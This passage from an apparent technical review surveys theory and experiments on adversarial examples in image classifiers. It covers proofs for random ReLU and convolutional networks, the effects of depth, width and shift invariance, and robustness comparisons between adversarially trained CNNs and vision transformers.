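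Clean test accuracy was still improving, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. The attacks also changed each pixel by only 0.08 percent of the brightness range at most, which is a fifth of the step between adjacent brightness levels. Under the larger changes usually allowed, ordinary networks misclassify nearly every attacked image, no matter when training stops.

### Adversarial examples in random networks

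A large gradient at one point does not prove that an adversarial example is nearby, because the gradient could shrink as soon as the input changes. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that this does not happen in many random networks. For almost any choice of random weights, following the gradient from an input $x$ reverses the sign of the output within an l2 distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors. Their networks were fully connected, with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before.

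The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, even one for which some other classifier would be robust. The fragility it describes therefore comes from the network, whereas in arguments about high-dimensional spheres it comes from the data.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, replaced the requirement of shrinking widths with a much milder condition. They showed that random networks of fixed depth are fragile because they are almost linear over a fairly large region around each input. They also proved that a random network whose depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs computes nearly the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples. This counts against the idea that error growth with depth causes the vulnerability, because very deep random networks should then be the most fragile.

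Montanari and Wu removed the limits on width altogether in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), but still only for fully connected networks.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gave the first proof that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples. Each position in the input holds a list of numbers, one per channel, such as the three colour values of a pixel. Rotating all these lists in the same way has the same effect as rotating the random filters, which leaves the filters' probability distribution unchanged. For some activation functions, the output is positive for exactly half of the rotated inputs and negative for the other half. When the number of dimensions is large, nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign.

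The distance in this proof is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{c}$ for $c$ channels. A photograph has only three colour channels, so we learn almost nothing about it from this result. The proof also gives no method for finding the perturbation.

### Why one gradient step is enough

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, by Amit Daniely and Idan Mehalel, closed most of this gap in February 2026. It proves that, with probability at least 95 percent, a single gradient step of constant length reverses the sign of a random convolutional network's output. Let $H$ be the output and $x$ an input of $N$ numbers, none larger than 1 in size. The proof combines three lemmas, each true with high probability for constants $a$ and $C$:

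1. The output is small: $|H(x)| \le a$.
2. The gradient is not small: $\|\nabla H(x)\| \ge C$.
3. The gradient changes by at most $C/3$ anywhere within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$.

Within that distance, the gradient's norm is at least $C - C/3 = 2C/3$. Suppose the output is positive. Moving the input downhill for the full distance lowers the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3},$$

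which is more than $a$, so the sign changes. The gradient's direction hardly changes either, so one straight step can do the work of a long curved path.

Convolution matters in the third lemma, where Daniely and Mehalel needed to show that no layer can stretch a difference too far. They split each convolution into separate frequencies, as Szegedy and colleagues did to calculate AlexNet's norms, and proved that all the stretching factors stay below a constant. The gradient is also spread thinly over many positions, so a short step changes the slopes of too few units to alter the gradient much.

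The step has a fixed length, while a typical input's length grows with $\sqrt{N}$, so the perturbation's relative size is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. Ignoring constants, that is 1.8 percent when $N$ is 3,072 and 0.26 percent when $N$ is 150,528.

These networks have not been trained on any data, so overfitting cannot explain their fragility. The fragility also does not require large amplification in each layer, because the limit on stretching does not grow with image size.

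Even a single linear layer is vulnerable to small perturbations. A random linear classifier has a weight vector $w$ that is nearly perpendicular to any given image $x$, so its score $w \cdot x$ is typically only about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$. Moving the image a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$ against $w$ cancels that score. This distance is of the same order as in the convolutional network. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5, the l2 distance is about 0.5, which is also the usual l2 limit.

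### What the theorem leaves out

The 2026 theorem covers a narrower class of networks than the one Daniely studied in 2025:

- The number of layers is fixed, and the constants depend on it.
- The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU itself but includes smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLUs too.
- The number of channels cannot increase too much from one layer to the next, and every layer needs at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions.
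- Every layer keeps the same grid of positions, with no pooling or strides.

AlexNet violates several of these conditions because it uses ReLUs, strides and pooling, and its first layer turns 3 channels into 96. The theorem therefore applies to a simplified version of the networks used in practice.

### From random weights to trained ones

A random network's answers mean nothing, so reversing one does not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Training can also move the decision boundary much further from the data. On Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white images, for example, a random linear classifier would be fragile, but the trained SVM had no adversarial examples. The theorems therefore explain why networks start out fragile but not why they remain fragile after ordinary training.

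Experiments suggest that some of the fragility remains. Daniely and Schacham trained fully connected networks with two to eight layers to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled each image to a length of 28, so that $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equals 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. Adding layers therefore did not make the networks robust, though this distance is several times what the theorem suggests when its constants are ignored.

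However, the mechanism may change during training. Adversarial perturbations followed the directions that Roth and colleagues' trained networks stretched most, but this did not happen in their random network. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are fragile for the same reason as random ones.

A few theorems do cover trained networks. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof for networks whose weights barely change during training, and others for networks with one hidden layer, where gradient-based training favours solutions that have adversarial examples. Neither setting includes deep convolutional networks that learn new features.

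### Depth and width

Geuchen and colleagues also studied how depth affects the Lipschitz constant of random ReLU networks. With He initialization, the constant of a network with one hidden layer lies between two numbers that do not depend on the size of the input. For deeper networks, their lower bound does not rise with depth, but their upper bound contains a factor of $(3\sqrt{2})^L$ for $L$ hidden layers, which is about 1.9 million for ten layers. The constant could therefore grow exponentially with depth or not at all.

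Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, found that the effect of depth depends on the starting weights. They measured how much small random perturbations change the output of fully connected networks on MNIST. This sensitivity rose with depth under He initialization but fell under LeCun initialization, which halves the variance of the weights.

Much of that contrast may reflect a difference in scale. Before training, switching from one rule to the other in a ReLU network without biases only multiplies the output by a fixed number, which leaves the decision boundaries unchanged. The theory for deep networks also assumes that training hardly changes the weights. In addition, a network's response to random perturbations is a poor guide to its response to adversarial ones.

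Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, tested how depth affects adversarial robustness. They started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five blocks each. They gave each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. The most robust network had nine blocks in its first stage, seven in its second and one in its third, while the standard design ranked 45th.

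They also varied one stage at a time. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. If every extra layer simply added to the error, removing blocks from any stage should have helped.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much attacks changed each block's output relative to the change in the pixels. The ratio rose from block to block within a stage and dropped at the start of the next. The drop may be partly due to their measure, which sums the changes over all activations, because each new stage has about half as many activations as the last.

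These design choices have a modest effect. At about 67 million parameters, narrowing the last stage and widening the others raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.18 to 50.03 percent with plain adversarial training, and from 51.83 to 53.46 percent with TRADES. Using the best checkpoint instead of the last one raised the standard network's robust accuracy by more, from 46.06 to 49.18 percent with plain adversarial training. Overfitting can therefore affect the robustness of adversarially trained networks more than the arrangement of their layers does.

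*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports a larger search, covering 343 combinations of depth and 512 of width. Its results also favour fewer blocks in the last stage. But for a given amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, the opposite of what one would expect if depth were the problem. Both searches used adversarial training, so they provide little evidence about how depth affects ordinary networks.

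### How shift invariance can shrink the margin

Convolution gives networks some shift invariance, which means they tend to give the same answer when an object moves across the picture. This helps accuracy, but Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, showed that it can also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Their simplest example has two images, a white dot and a black dot on grey. Suppose grey is 0, white is 1, black is −1 and each image has 1,024 pixels. A linear classifier can rely on the dot's pixel alone, so an attacker has to turn the dot grey, a change with an l2 norm of 1. A shift-invariant linear classifier must give every pixel the same weight because the dot could be anywhere, so it can use only the total brightness. An attacker can reduce that total to zero in the white-dot image by darkening every pixel by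 1/1,024. This change has a norm of only 1/32, and the dot stays plainly visible.

In general, the distance falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{d}$. Singla and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide convolutional network with one hidden layer and global average pooling has the same weakness, and they also observed it in a real network.

Their best-controlled experiment used MNIST and networks with a single layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the layer is fully connected. Adding padding lets the filters slide and makes the network more shift-invariant. As the padding grew from 0 to 28 pixels, the share of images that kept their label when shifted rose from 18 to 98 percent, and robust accuracy fell.

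On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a sparse fully connected network were less shift-invariant than ResNets, and their accuracy fell more slowly as attacks grew stronger. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the networks differ in many other ways, and AlexNet and the fully connected network had lower clean accuracy.

Shift invariance does not always reduce robustness. Singla and colleagues made one artificial dataset from random perpendicular vectors and another from waves of different frequencies. On the random data, with 50 vectors per class, the convolutional network was less robust than the fully connected one: the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.033 for the former and 0.113 for the latter. On the waves, the convolutional network was more robust, at 0.272 against 0.129. A shifted wave is a combination of waves already in its class, so shifting adds no new directions to the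 data. Singla and colleagues tentatively concluded that invariance reduces robustness when it reduces the margin between classes.

Sharing weights across positions was originally a way to limit overfitting, yet it can make a network easier to attack. This does not fit easily with the common explanation that overfitting causes adversarial vulnerability.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

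If convolution were the main cause, image classifiers without it should be much less vulnerable to attack. Vision transformers instead divide a picture into patches and use self-attention to combine information from all of them. Early comparisons found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. Singla and colleagues, who made one of these comparisons, suggested that their weaker shift invariance might be the reason.

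Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks and trained the two differently. They compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million. With ordinary training, both classified about 77 percent of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Under AutoAttack with a limit of 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step, the transformer still classified 22.1 percent correctly and ResNet-50 17.8 percent. At the standard limit of 4/255, neither classified any correctly.

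They then trained both networks on adversarial examples. DeiT-S normally uses strong data augmentation, which made adversarial training collapse until they introduced it gradually. They also tried replacing the ResNet's ReLUs with GELU, the transformer's activation function, which is a smooth curve of similar shape. The table gives accuracy in percent, with attacks limited to 4/255.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
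|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Changing the activation function improved the ResNet by about nine points under AutoAttack and eliminated the transformer's lead. Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to the new function's smoothness, since the ReLU's sharp corner weakens adversarial training. However, the transformer trained poorly with the ResNet's settings.

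Training methods also explained a large difference in accuracy under another kind of attack, which pastes small textured patches onto the image. With their usual training, DeiT-S kept 47.7 percent accuracy and the ResNet 19.7 percent. Training the ResNet with two of the transformer's augmentation methods raised its accuracy to 52.4 percent.

Reviews from 2026 broadly accept this conclusion. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) traces the early claims to unfair comparisons and reports that convolutional networks can match or beat transformers under strong gradient-based attacks. It also reports that transformers lose more accuracy than ResNets when an attack shifts the waves that make up an image. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study that found no consistent advantage for transformers after standard training, and a 2024 study in which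 a special form of regularization gave them an advantage. It notes that such comparisons are mostly empirical and do not analyse the role of attention in adversarial training.

Differences in training still complicate comparisons between the newest networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, from November 2026, examines two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255. ConvNeXt-L and both transformers trained for 300 passes through the data with strong augmentation, while ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a different optimizer. A gap between the two convolutional networks could therefore come from either training or design. In Bunzel's survey, ConvNeXt-L's robust accuracy is within about two points of the best transformer's.
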